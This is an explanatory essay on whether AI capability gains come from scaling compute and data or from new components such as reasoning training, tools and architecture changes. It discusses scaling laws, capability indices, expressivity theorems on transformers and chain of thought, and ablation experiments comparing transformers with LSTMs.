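# Do gains in AI capability come from scale alone or from adding new functional components?

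## What counts as scale and what counts as a new component

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. By picking one token after another, it writes answers, code, or commands for other software. In 2019 the best models could write a few coherent paragraphs, and by late 2026 they were carrying out research projects.

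Developers have improved AI models in two ways. They have increased scale, which is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training text and the amount of computing power, or compute. They have also added functional components. A functional component is a new part or training stage with its own job, such as a browser that the model can operate or a further round of training that rewards correct solutions. How much each has contributed matters for forecasting AI, because compute budgets are fairly predictable a few years ahead, while inventions are not.

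### How developers build and run a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Sebastian Raschka explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that each block contains attention, a feedforward module, normalization and shortcut connections. Attention, the distinctive part, lets the network's representation of one token draw on any earlier token. The feedforward module then transforms each token's representation separately. Normalization and shortcut connections mostly keep a deep stack trainable.

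Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true next tokens slightly more probable. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

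Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions carried out well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. People can also use more compute when they run the model, by having it write out a long chain of thought before it answers, or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. The model usually runs inside a scaffold (many engineers call it a harness), which is software that passes it files, runs its commands and returns the results. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model get at that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

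### Four kinds of component

The oldest kind of new component is a change in network design. Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks, above all the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time and carries a running state forward. The transformer replaced this recurrence with attention. Training stages, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, change the network's parameters but not its design. Methods of computing an answer, such as generating a chain of thought or taking a vote among several sampled answers, change neither. The last kind is outside the network and includes calculators, browsers, memory stores, and the scaffolds that connect them.

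*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a model after pretraining and sorts them into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution selection and data generation. Most of these components were cheap to add, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Running costs varied much more. A model that writes out its steps costs about 10 times as much to run as one that answers directly, and a method that generates 100 candidate solutions and has a second model rate them costs about 200 times as much.

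Real systems can belong to more than one of these kinds. A reasoning model, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write useful chains of thought, combines a training stage with a way of computing an answer. Some designs are also hard to classify as either a new component or added scale. Raschka describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends its data through the same 22 blocks twice. This loop is a design change, but it also increases compute. The model has the block parameters of a 22-block network and uses roughly as much compute as a 44-block one. According to press reports that OpenAI has not confirmed, its GPT-6 Astra model also loops, though Raschka suspects that better training recipes and data explain most of that model's success.

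Data is the hardest case to classify. More text counts as scale, but better text is neither scale nor a component in the usual sense. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from almost six years later. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, as the essay's author guesses, the later model should be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two networks look fairly similar. The essay's two explanations are that a few design changes help more at larger scale and that developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from another model's output, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

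### Three measures

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a base model predicts text that it did not train on. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 0.5, the loss on the token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. If it is 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text, and lower is better. Even a small drop in loss can matter, since a drop of 0.16 means that the typical probability on the correct token rose by about 17 percent.

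Loss measures only pretraining, so a model that has gone through a year of reinforcement learning has the same pretraining loss as the base model it started from. Comparing losses between companies is also risky, because they may split text into tokens differently, which gives different losses for equally good predictions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes in the finished model, post-training and all. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one number per model. The difficulty is that GPT-3-era models and current ones hardly ever took the same tests. Epoch AI handles this with a method from educational testing, which estimates a capability C for each model together with a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark:

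expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model at 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula determines the spacing of the points, so a rise from 130 to 140 is not necessarily as much new ability as a rise from 140 to 150.

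Compute-equivalent gain, unlike the two previous measures, puts a component and an increase in scale into the same unit. Suppose an old design needs 4 units of training compute to reach some score, and a new design needs 1. The gain is 4 divided by 1, or 4x. A laboratory with 10 units of compute that adopts the new design can train as if it had 40 units and the old design. Forecasters call those 40 units its effective compute. Davidson and colleagues take a model trained with compute C, add the enhancement, measure the new performance, and estimate the compute C′ needed to match it without the enhancement. The gain is C′/C.

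The ratio is less reliable than it looks because it varies by task and leaves out the compute needed to run the model. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the human-feedback training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, gave a gain of more than 3,900x for following instructions and more than 130x on some other language benchmarks, but they found no gain on many more. For the method that rates 100 candidates, the ratio includes the full improvement but not the 200-fold increase in compute needed to run it.

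The gain from a new component can also depend on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the transformer's gain over other designs as a single figure, 7.2x, with an interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs directly and found a gain of 7.9x at one level of loss and 29x at a lower level, which is harder to reach. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain grows with training compute, and no single figure is right for that gain.

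In some cases the gain is undefined. Suppose the old design's loss levels off at 1.8 however much compute it gets, and the new design reaches 1.7. No amount of compute would get the old design to 1.7, so C′, the compute it would need, has no value, and neither does the ratio. For example, a network whose training ended in June cannot report a share price from July, whatever its size, but a much smaller network with a browser can.

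Outside clear cases like the share price, researchers can't establish that such a gain is infinite, because they can't observe what happens "at any compute". They can observe only that the largest old-style model anyone trained fell short. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the training compute, so Davidson and colleagues could write only "more than 20x". The true figure might be 25, or there might be no amount of compute that would close the gap on some of those tasks.

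### From GPT-2 to the agents of late 2026

OpenAI's models are the most convenient sequence to compare because the company has named them in a mostly continuous series. It has not published the size of a flagship model since GPT-3, so any account of what grew after 2020 relies partly on outside estimates. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, from AI Futures Project, provides the figure for GPT-4.5. The scores come from a version of the index in which Epoch AI rated models released up to December 2025.

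| Date | Model | What grew | What was new | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | Parameters (to 1.5 billion) and web text | Very little; the transformer was two years old | – |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Parameters (to 175 billion), data, compute | Solved examples placed in the prompt | – |
| Jan 2022 | InstructGPT | Nothing much | Post-training on human feedback | 104.6 |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | Pretraining | Images as input | 125.8 |
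| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Little, by pretraining loss | Speech, images and text in one network | 128.3 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | Reinforcement learning; compute per answer | Trained chains of thought | 142.3 |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Network, to about 5 times GPT-4o | Very little | 137.2 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | Reinforcement learning | Tool use in the middle of reasoning | 146.8 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Undisclosed | Automatic choice between quick and long answers | 150.0 |
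| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Much stronger computer use; a faster harness | – |

GPT-2 is as close as the sequence comes to pure scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* reported that it could do some rudimentary translation, question answering and summarization without training aimed at any of them. InstructGPT is nearly the opposite case, in which a new component was added. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reports that the company added training with people in the loop to GPT-3, and that the resulting model followed users' intentions much better than GPT-3 did.

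o1 and GPT-4.5 came out two months apart. GPT-4.5 was a much larger network but lacked o1's reasoning training, and o1 scored five points higher. There is a small gap between Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for the two models (139.9 to 143.8 for o1, 131.4 to 139.3 for GPT-4.5). Epoch AI also finds that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, appeared in September 2024.

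By 2026, developers have built several components on top of one another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the company updated its Codex harness the same day to speed up computer use. Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained network to start from, the chains of thought come from reinforcement learning, and the harness is of little use without a model that can plan. Functional layering is this kind of progress, where developers build each new component on the ones already in place. It is unrelated to the layers of a neural network, which are the transformer's stacked blocks.

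### Why "scale alone" has more than one meaning

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models back to GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) saw little difference in the data between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A change in how the models split up text may distort this comparison. He concluded that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. The ECI rose from 125.8 to 152.0 over the same period.

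That counts against scale if scale means bigger pretraining runs. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, and developers have greatly increased the amount. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls the mid-2023 results that convinced his team that reasoning models would work. The team was impressed that it would be able to scale the training. When AI Futures Project tried to guess how OpenAI would build GPT-5, it considered plans in which post-training took 50 or 90 percent of the compute. Someone who credits scale, meaning total training compute, can therefore accept everything in Mowshowitz's reading.

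It is sensible to count adding a training stage as a new component and later enlarging that stage as scale. By that convention, much of o1's improvement came from a new component, while the improvement from o1 to o3 came more from scale.

When a model gets both more compute and a new component, it can be hard to divide the credit for the gain between them. Suppose a model scores 40 on a benchmark. Ten times the compute would raise the score to 45, and so would a new training stage on the original compute budget, but the two together would raise it to 70. If the compute is counted first, scale gets credit for 5 points and the training stage for 25, and if the stage is counted first, the shares are reversed. Because 20 of the 30 points come only from combining the two, any percentage split depends on the order of counting. Such interactions seem to be common. Davidson and colleagues note that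 chain-of-thought prompting typically helps bigger models more, and that many enhancements only start to work once a model is large enough.

### The positions

The boldest view is that scale alone suffices. In its strong form, a developer could keep the transformer and next-token prediction, change only the quantities, and every ability would eventually appear. Its defenders have in mind evidence such as GPT-2's ability to translate, which appeared without anyone building a translation component. In the weak form, new components help only by saving money. Any reasonably general design would eventually reach the same abilities, and a better design would reach them for less. In terms of the measure above, this means that every component has a finite compute-equivalent gain.

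In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki takes a more moderate view. He grants that modern AI involves a variety of methods, but argues that they are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, scale is the main driver of capability. In a strong version of the view, post-training and tools add no ability and only bring out what the base model already contains. In a weaker version, they do add ability, and how much depends on the quality of the base model. The observation that enhancements help large models more supports the weaker version, but it equally supports the view that the enhancements are what matters and a large model is only a prerequisite.

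Others hold that components open abilities that scale does not. The strong version of this claim requires an undefined gain, meaning that the old design cannot reach the result with any amount of compute. The weak version requires only that the old design would need more compute than anyone could afford. The difference doesn't matter to an engineer choosing what to build next year, but it matters over decades, because compute may become affordable while a true ceiling would remain. The share-price example proves the strong version for access to information. Whether it also holds for reasoning or planning is much harder to settle, and mathematics and controlled experiments are more useful for that question than a list of product releases.

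The last position, which can be combined with any of the others, holds that environments decide which abilities appear. An environment here is whatever places demands on a system and rewards some abilities over others, such as a body of text, a set of graded tasks, or an animal's habitat. In the strong form, an ability appears only when something in training requires it, while in the weak form, the demands determine which abilities develop early and become strong. Computer use fits this view. In the training loop Raschka describes, the model receives a task and screenshots and produces mouse clicks and key presses, a harness carries them out on a real operating system, and the model's parameters are updated based on success or failure. According to press reports, OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for this training, and Raschka found GPT-6 Astra furthest ahead of its rivals in computer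 use.

GPT-2 looks like a counterexample because nobody trained it specifically to translate. A defender can point out that web text contains passages alongside their translations, and that predicting the second passage requires some translation. But unless someone specifies beforehand what an environment demands, a defender can claim that it required almost any ability.

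## What theory predicts from scaling and from network design

The case for scale rests on a reading of AI's history and on equations fitted to training runs, while the case for new components is supported by theorems about what certain networks cannot compute. People often claim more than either body of evidence supports.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation had outperformed other approaches by a large margin. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In each case, Sutton says,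 researchers built what they knew into their systems and got a quick improvement, but then stalled while a method that could use more compute overtook them.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton objects to building human knowledge of a domain into AI systems, but not to new methods, although people sometimes read the essay as an argument for scale alone. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get. The essay is therefore mostly a guide to which components will last. The transformer's attention meets Sutton's standard because it contains no facts about language, while a hand-written grammar does not.

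*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, goes further. Gwern was reacting to GPT-3, a scaled-up GPT-2 that could pick up a new task from a few examples. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once developers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasts this with a view he attributes to DeepMind at the time, that researchers would have to invent equivalents of the brain's modules one by one and make each very large. That view is close to functional layering.

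Gwern argued that learning to predict text could lead to reasoning, and described training as a series of stages. A model first learns which letters are common, which cuts its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning words and punctuation brings the error to 3 or 4 bits, and learning which words go together brings it to about 2. The remaining errors are rare and hard to fix. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" for someone called Janelle lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits, and remembering ten sentences later that a character has died lowers it by far less. Once a model has learned everything easy, it can improve only by getting these cases right. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits and argued that a model that matched it would have to understand what people understand.

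He has since found a problem with this. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he notes that even GPT-2 appears to beat people at predicting the next token, though it is far worse at almost everything else. People seem to predict better on the tokens that matter, and a model can apparently match the human average by being extremely good at unimportant ones. Reaching human-level loss therefore doesn't guarantee human-level understanding.

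### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how loss changes with scale in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law, which means that multiplying the number of parameters by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent when data and compute were plentiful. The network's shape had little effect, and a wide network of 6 blocks came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

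Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

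Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer must therefore train a larger model on less data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of compute.

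The constants they published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their own estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With those values, the formula gives the following losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
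|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1x | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 10x | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100x | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053, which raises the typical probability on the correct token by about 5 percent. Size alone isn't enough, because an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's text would still do worse than a 700-billion-parameter network trained on ten times as much text (last row).

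The advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent, but that this made no real difference to the result. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers train small models on far more text than the ratio recommends because small models are cheap to run.

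The predicted losses are less reliable than the ratio. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the formula is inaccurate when model size and data are far out of proportion, because it adds the two sources of loss as if they were independent. Increasing both together helps more than the formula predicts. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power corrects most of the error. On their own training runs, this cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.17 percent to 0.70 percent. At a loss of about 2, a 5 percent error is 0.1, which is more than the total reduction in loss from 100 times the compute in the table.

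*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is no settled explanation for why loss follows a power law. Extrapolating the power law therefore assumes that an observed trend will continue, without an established theory of why it should.

### A law for one recipe

The constants in a scaling law are specific to one combination of network design, data, tokenizer and training procedure. Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed partly because Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking parameter adjustments during training) for runs of every length. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for Gopher's compute budget, the Chinchilla results imply a best model size of 40 billion parameters on one collection of web text and 73 billion on another, though the two figures come from different fitting methods. *Training Optimal Large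 Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right. These models had similar exponents to ordinary language models but needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for the best result.

In these terms, a new component changes the constants, and its effect depends heavily on which constant changes. Combining size and data gives a simpler law, L = E + K/C^a, where C is compute and the estimates above imply that a is about 0.18. If a new design lowers only K, its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale. For example, a 20 percent cut in K is equivalent to using about 3.5 times the compute. If the design raises the exponent a, the gain changes with scale, and if it lowers E, the gain eventually becomes undefined.

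*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents are fixed and that researchers should study the coefficients. If so, a new design can only reduce the compute needed by a constant factor. Gwern also cites the similar exponents of different designs as a reason to doubt that any architecture is special. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, described earlier, doesn't fit this view.

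It is harder to tell whether a component can lower E. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the randomness of text itself, which no design could reduce. But they estimated E by fitting the formula to one kind of network, the transformer. If transformers could never learn some pattern in text, the resulting error would be included in E, and the fit could not separate it from the randomness.

### From loss to abilities

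These equations predict loss, and nobody can tell from a loss of 1.886 whether a model can write a working program. The GPT-3-era essay *larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that loss would keep falling but expected larger models to produce more text that sounds like abstract reasoning without becoming smarter in any new way. Gwern expected the opposite, but he had no forecast of specific abilities either. He asked himself what a further 30 percent drop in loss would bring and answered "I don't know", and he knew of no one who did.

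Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly, which made forecasting look even harder. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as three-digit addition, accuracy stayed near zero over a very large increase in training compute, then rose sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get the whole answer right 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time, so steady improvement per token looks like a sudden jump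 in correct answers. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some benchmarks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Gwern had suggested a mechanism that could produce real jumps. A network can memorize individual sums at first, but with enough examples the memorized table takes up more room than the rule for addition, and training then favors the rule.

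Both sides of this dispute accept that larger models of the same design can do things that smaller ones can't do reliably, so the case for scale doesn't depend on which side is right. They disagree about whether anyone can predict those abilities. A smooth curve helps forecasters only if they know what to measure before the jump. All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a program with one wrong line may not run.

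### Whether the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the same scaling laws imply terrible returns on compute. Kaplan's exponent for compute is 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. This is hard to see in the published graphs because both axes are logarithmic. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much again. Ord observes that when a method's compute needs grow this steeply, computer scientists usually conclude that it is brute force. He adds that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed by a constant factor each year but have not made the curve less steep.

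The million-fold figure depends on counting all of the loss, including the part that no model could remove. With the re-estimated constants, a Chinchilla-like model can never halve its total loss of 1.974, because 1.817 of it is irreducible. Halving the other 0.157 takes about 50 times the compute, which is a large increase but far less than a million-fold. Gwern's stages suggest another reply, that the valuable abilities may come with the last small drops in loss.

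Ord attributes the enthusiasm for scaling to the fact that laboratories could afford to spend much more. Training runs were so cheap by the standards of large companies that budgets could grow thousands of times over, and the value of the resulting models might rise faster than their measured quality. This works as long as budgets can keep multiplying. When they can't, a component that matches the gain from ten times the compute becomes very attractive, because the alternative is to spend ten times as much.

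### What a network of fixed depth can compute

A transformer sends every token through the same number of blocks, and each block handles all the tokens at once. This makes training fast on thousands of chips. It also limits the number of steps the network can chain together, each using the result of the one before, to produce its next token.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, made this limit precise. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems a circuit can solve with a fixed number of levels, however long the input, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits for any network parallel enough to train at massive scale, so the parallelism that makes scaling practical may also restrict what the network can compute.

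Imagine five cups with a ball under one of them, and a list of instructions such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A person can find where the ball ends up by following the list one swap at a time. Computer scientists call this simulating a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a few states and changes state with each input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that simulating such machines is, in general, as hard as any problem in NC1, a class that theorists believe is larger than TC0. If it is, no transformer with a fixed number of blocks can solve the cup problem for lists of every length without writing out intermediate steps, whatever its training data.

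Writing down intermediate steps removes the limit. After each swap the model writes the ball's new position, and on its next pass it reads that position and one more instruction. Every pass is easy, and the written text does the job of a memory. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much power different amounts of writing add:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little, and they could find no concrete reasoning problem that such short chains would help with.
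- If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, including the cups.
- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of an efficiently solvable problem. Running a large model that many times may cost far too much in practice.

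*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved that T written steps are enough to carry out any circuit with T gates. In its experiments, chain of thought greatly improved the accuracy of models trained on tasks like the cup problem, especially in networks with few blocks.

This is the best theoretical evidence that a component can do what scale can't, but it depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1, which nobody had proved as of August 2026. That question might be settled soon, given how quickly AI is resolving related ones. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major conjecture from the 1970s, on the same day in November. A weaker limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. If a network stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, it can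 compute only functions in AC0, a still smaller class. Such a network can't always tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s.

The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length. At realistic lengths, the cup problem isn't much of an obstacle, because a network can merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds of merging cover 1,000 swaps, and twenty cover a million. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a construction of this kind for a family of reasoning questions, and its depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A defender of scale can fairly say that bigger models have more blocks and that a modest number is enough.

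That reply fails for problems with no known shortcut, such as computing the final output of a large logic circuit, where each gate can be evaluated only after the gates that feed it. The depth a network needs can then grow as fast as the longest chain of gates, and every extra block requires more parameters. Written steps and looped networks like the one Raschka describes both reuse the parameters the model already has. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped networks can match any deterministic chain of thought using as many loops as the chain has steps.

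The theorems establish whether any parameters can solve a problem perfectly on every input, which leaves a lot open about trained models. Training may never find such parameters even if they exist, and a model can get 95 percent of cases right on a problem that is formally out of its reach by learning shortcuts that usually work. The constructions for chain of thought also assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified normalization step. Researchers needed further work, including reinforcement learning, to find out how well real models could learn to use their written steps.

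Chain of thought would also meet Sutton's criteria, because it contains no knowledge of any subject and turns extra compute into better answers. In this case the component makes it possible to use more compute.

### Whether the mind has parts that training won't find

Another argument for components is that language models are superb at some tasks and oddly poor at others. One explanation is that many problems, like chess, can be handled well with enough computation, even by a method nothing like human thought. The other is that cognition consists of many largely unrelated parts, and that language models have acquired some and entirely lack others.

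If cognition has separate parts, a single architecture might never form some of them. Training strengthens whatever internal circuits reduce the loss, but it may stop strengthening circuits beyond a certain size, however many blocks the network has. Some abilities would then stay flat as models grow and improve sharply when developers add the right component.

The usual reply is that evolution produced all these parts without a plan, so a general learning method might produce them too, though perhaps only at a scale that no one has reached. The chain-of-thought theorems strengthen this reply because they show that a model that can write as many steps as it needs is a general-purpose computer, which could in principle run any algorithm that a part of the mind runs. A claim that such a model can't do something is therefore a claim that training won't teach it to. Reinforcement learning might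 even teach models to experiment with ways of training themselves.

Gwern adds evidence from biology. The human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, and the search for major mutations that would set it apart has failed. No learning rule proposed for the brain beats the standard algorithm for training neural networks. But he considers it an unsolved puzzle that people learn from orders of magnitude less data than language models do. He guesses that very large networks, trained aggressively on small and varied datasets, would learn more like people, though he rates the idea as unlikely.

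The argument from evolution also has a weakness, which is that evolution worked on vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. We can therefore infer little from its success about how much compute a learning algorithm would need to find a missing component.

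## Experiments that train old and new designs side by side

The most direct way to measure a component's contribution is to train networks with and without it, keep everything else the same, and compare how much compute each needs. The most thorough attempt for language models is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, released in November 2025 and later revised. An earlier statistical study of published models had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain which inventions accounted for that gain, which nobody had yet shown.

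### Swapping parts in a small transformer

Gundlach's team began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, built from the parts most developers use today. They replaced one part at a time with an alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Training to that loss takes roughly 10^15 operations, about one ten-millionth of the compute they assume for a notable 2023 model.

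| Part | Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the nonlinear step in the feedforward module | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Position encoding, which tracks word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
| Normalization | After each module to before it | 1.87x |
| Optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common versions | Under 1.05x |

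These gains don't simply multiply. When the team reverted four parts at once to approximate an early transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55 times. The team guesses that the parts of each design suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern network than in its original one.

All the changes they tested, including replacing the LSTM with the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9x at this scale. Adding rough figures from other work on data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts (a design explained below) brings the total to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

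### Two curves with different slopes

Most of the missing factor appeared when the team trained each design at many sizes. Their LSTMs had up to 20.5 million parameters and their transformers up to 29 million. They took 1.9 as the loss that no model could remove, and fitted a power law to the rest, where C is training compute:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

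The exponents matter most here. Ten times the compute cuts the transformer's removable loss by 19 percent and the LSTM's by 14 percent. To get the same 19 percent cut, the LSTM needs about 24 times the compute. So each time the transformer's budget grows tenfold, its advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. The two formulas give:

| Loss | Transformer compute | LSTM compute | Transformer's advantage |
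|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 7x |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25x |
| 3.4 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 210x |
| 2.9 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 7.3 × 10^23 | 1,100x |

The first two rows are slightly below the 7.9x and 29x that the team reports because the published constants are rounded. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 operations, so the rows after the first rely on extrapolating the LSTM's line.

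A plausible explanation is that the LSTM's running state has a fixed size, so it loses details of earlier text that attention can still look up. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that LSTMs matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Gundlach's team trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which probably made the LSTM look better than it would have on longer passages.

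The early and modern transformers, by contrast, have nearly parallel curves, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. The team treats the improvements between them as equally valuable at any scale. That is a fair reading of small runs, but if the difference in exponents is real, the gain would double as scale increased another ten-million-fold.

They found one other scale-dependent improvement, the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and text. The switch makes better use of the same compute without adding a component or more scale. The team calculated its value from Hoffmann's formula instead of training models, and assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's advice and then Hoffmann's.

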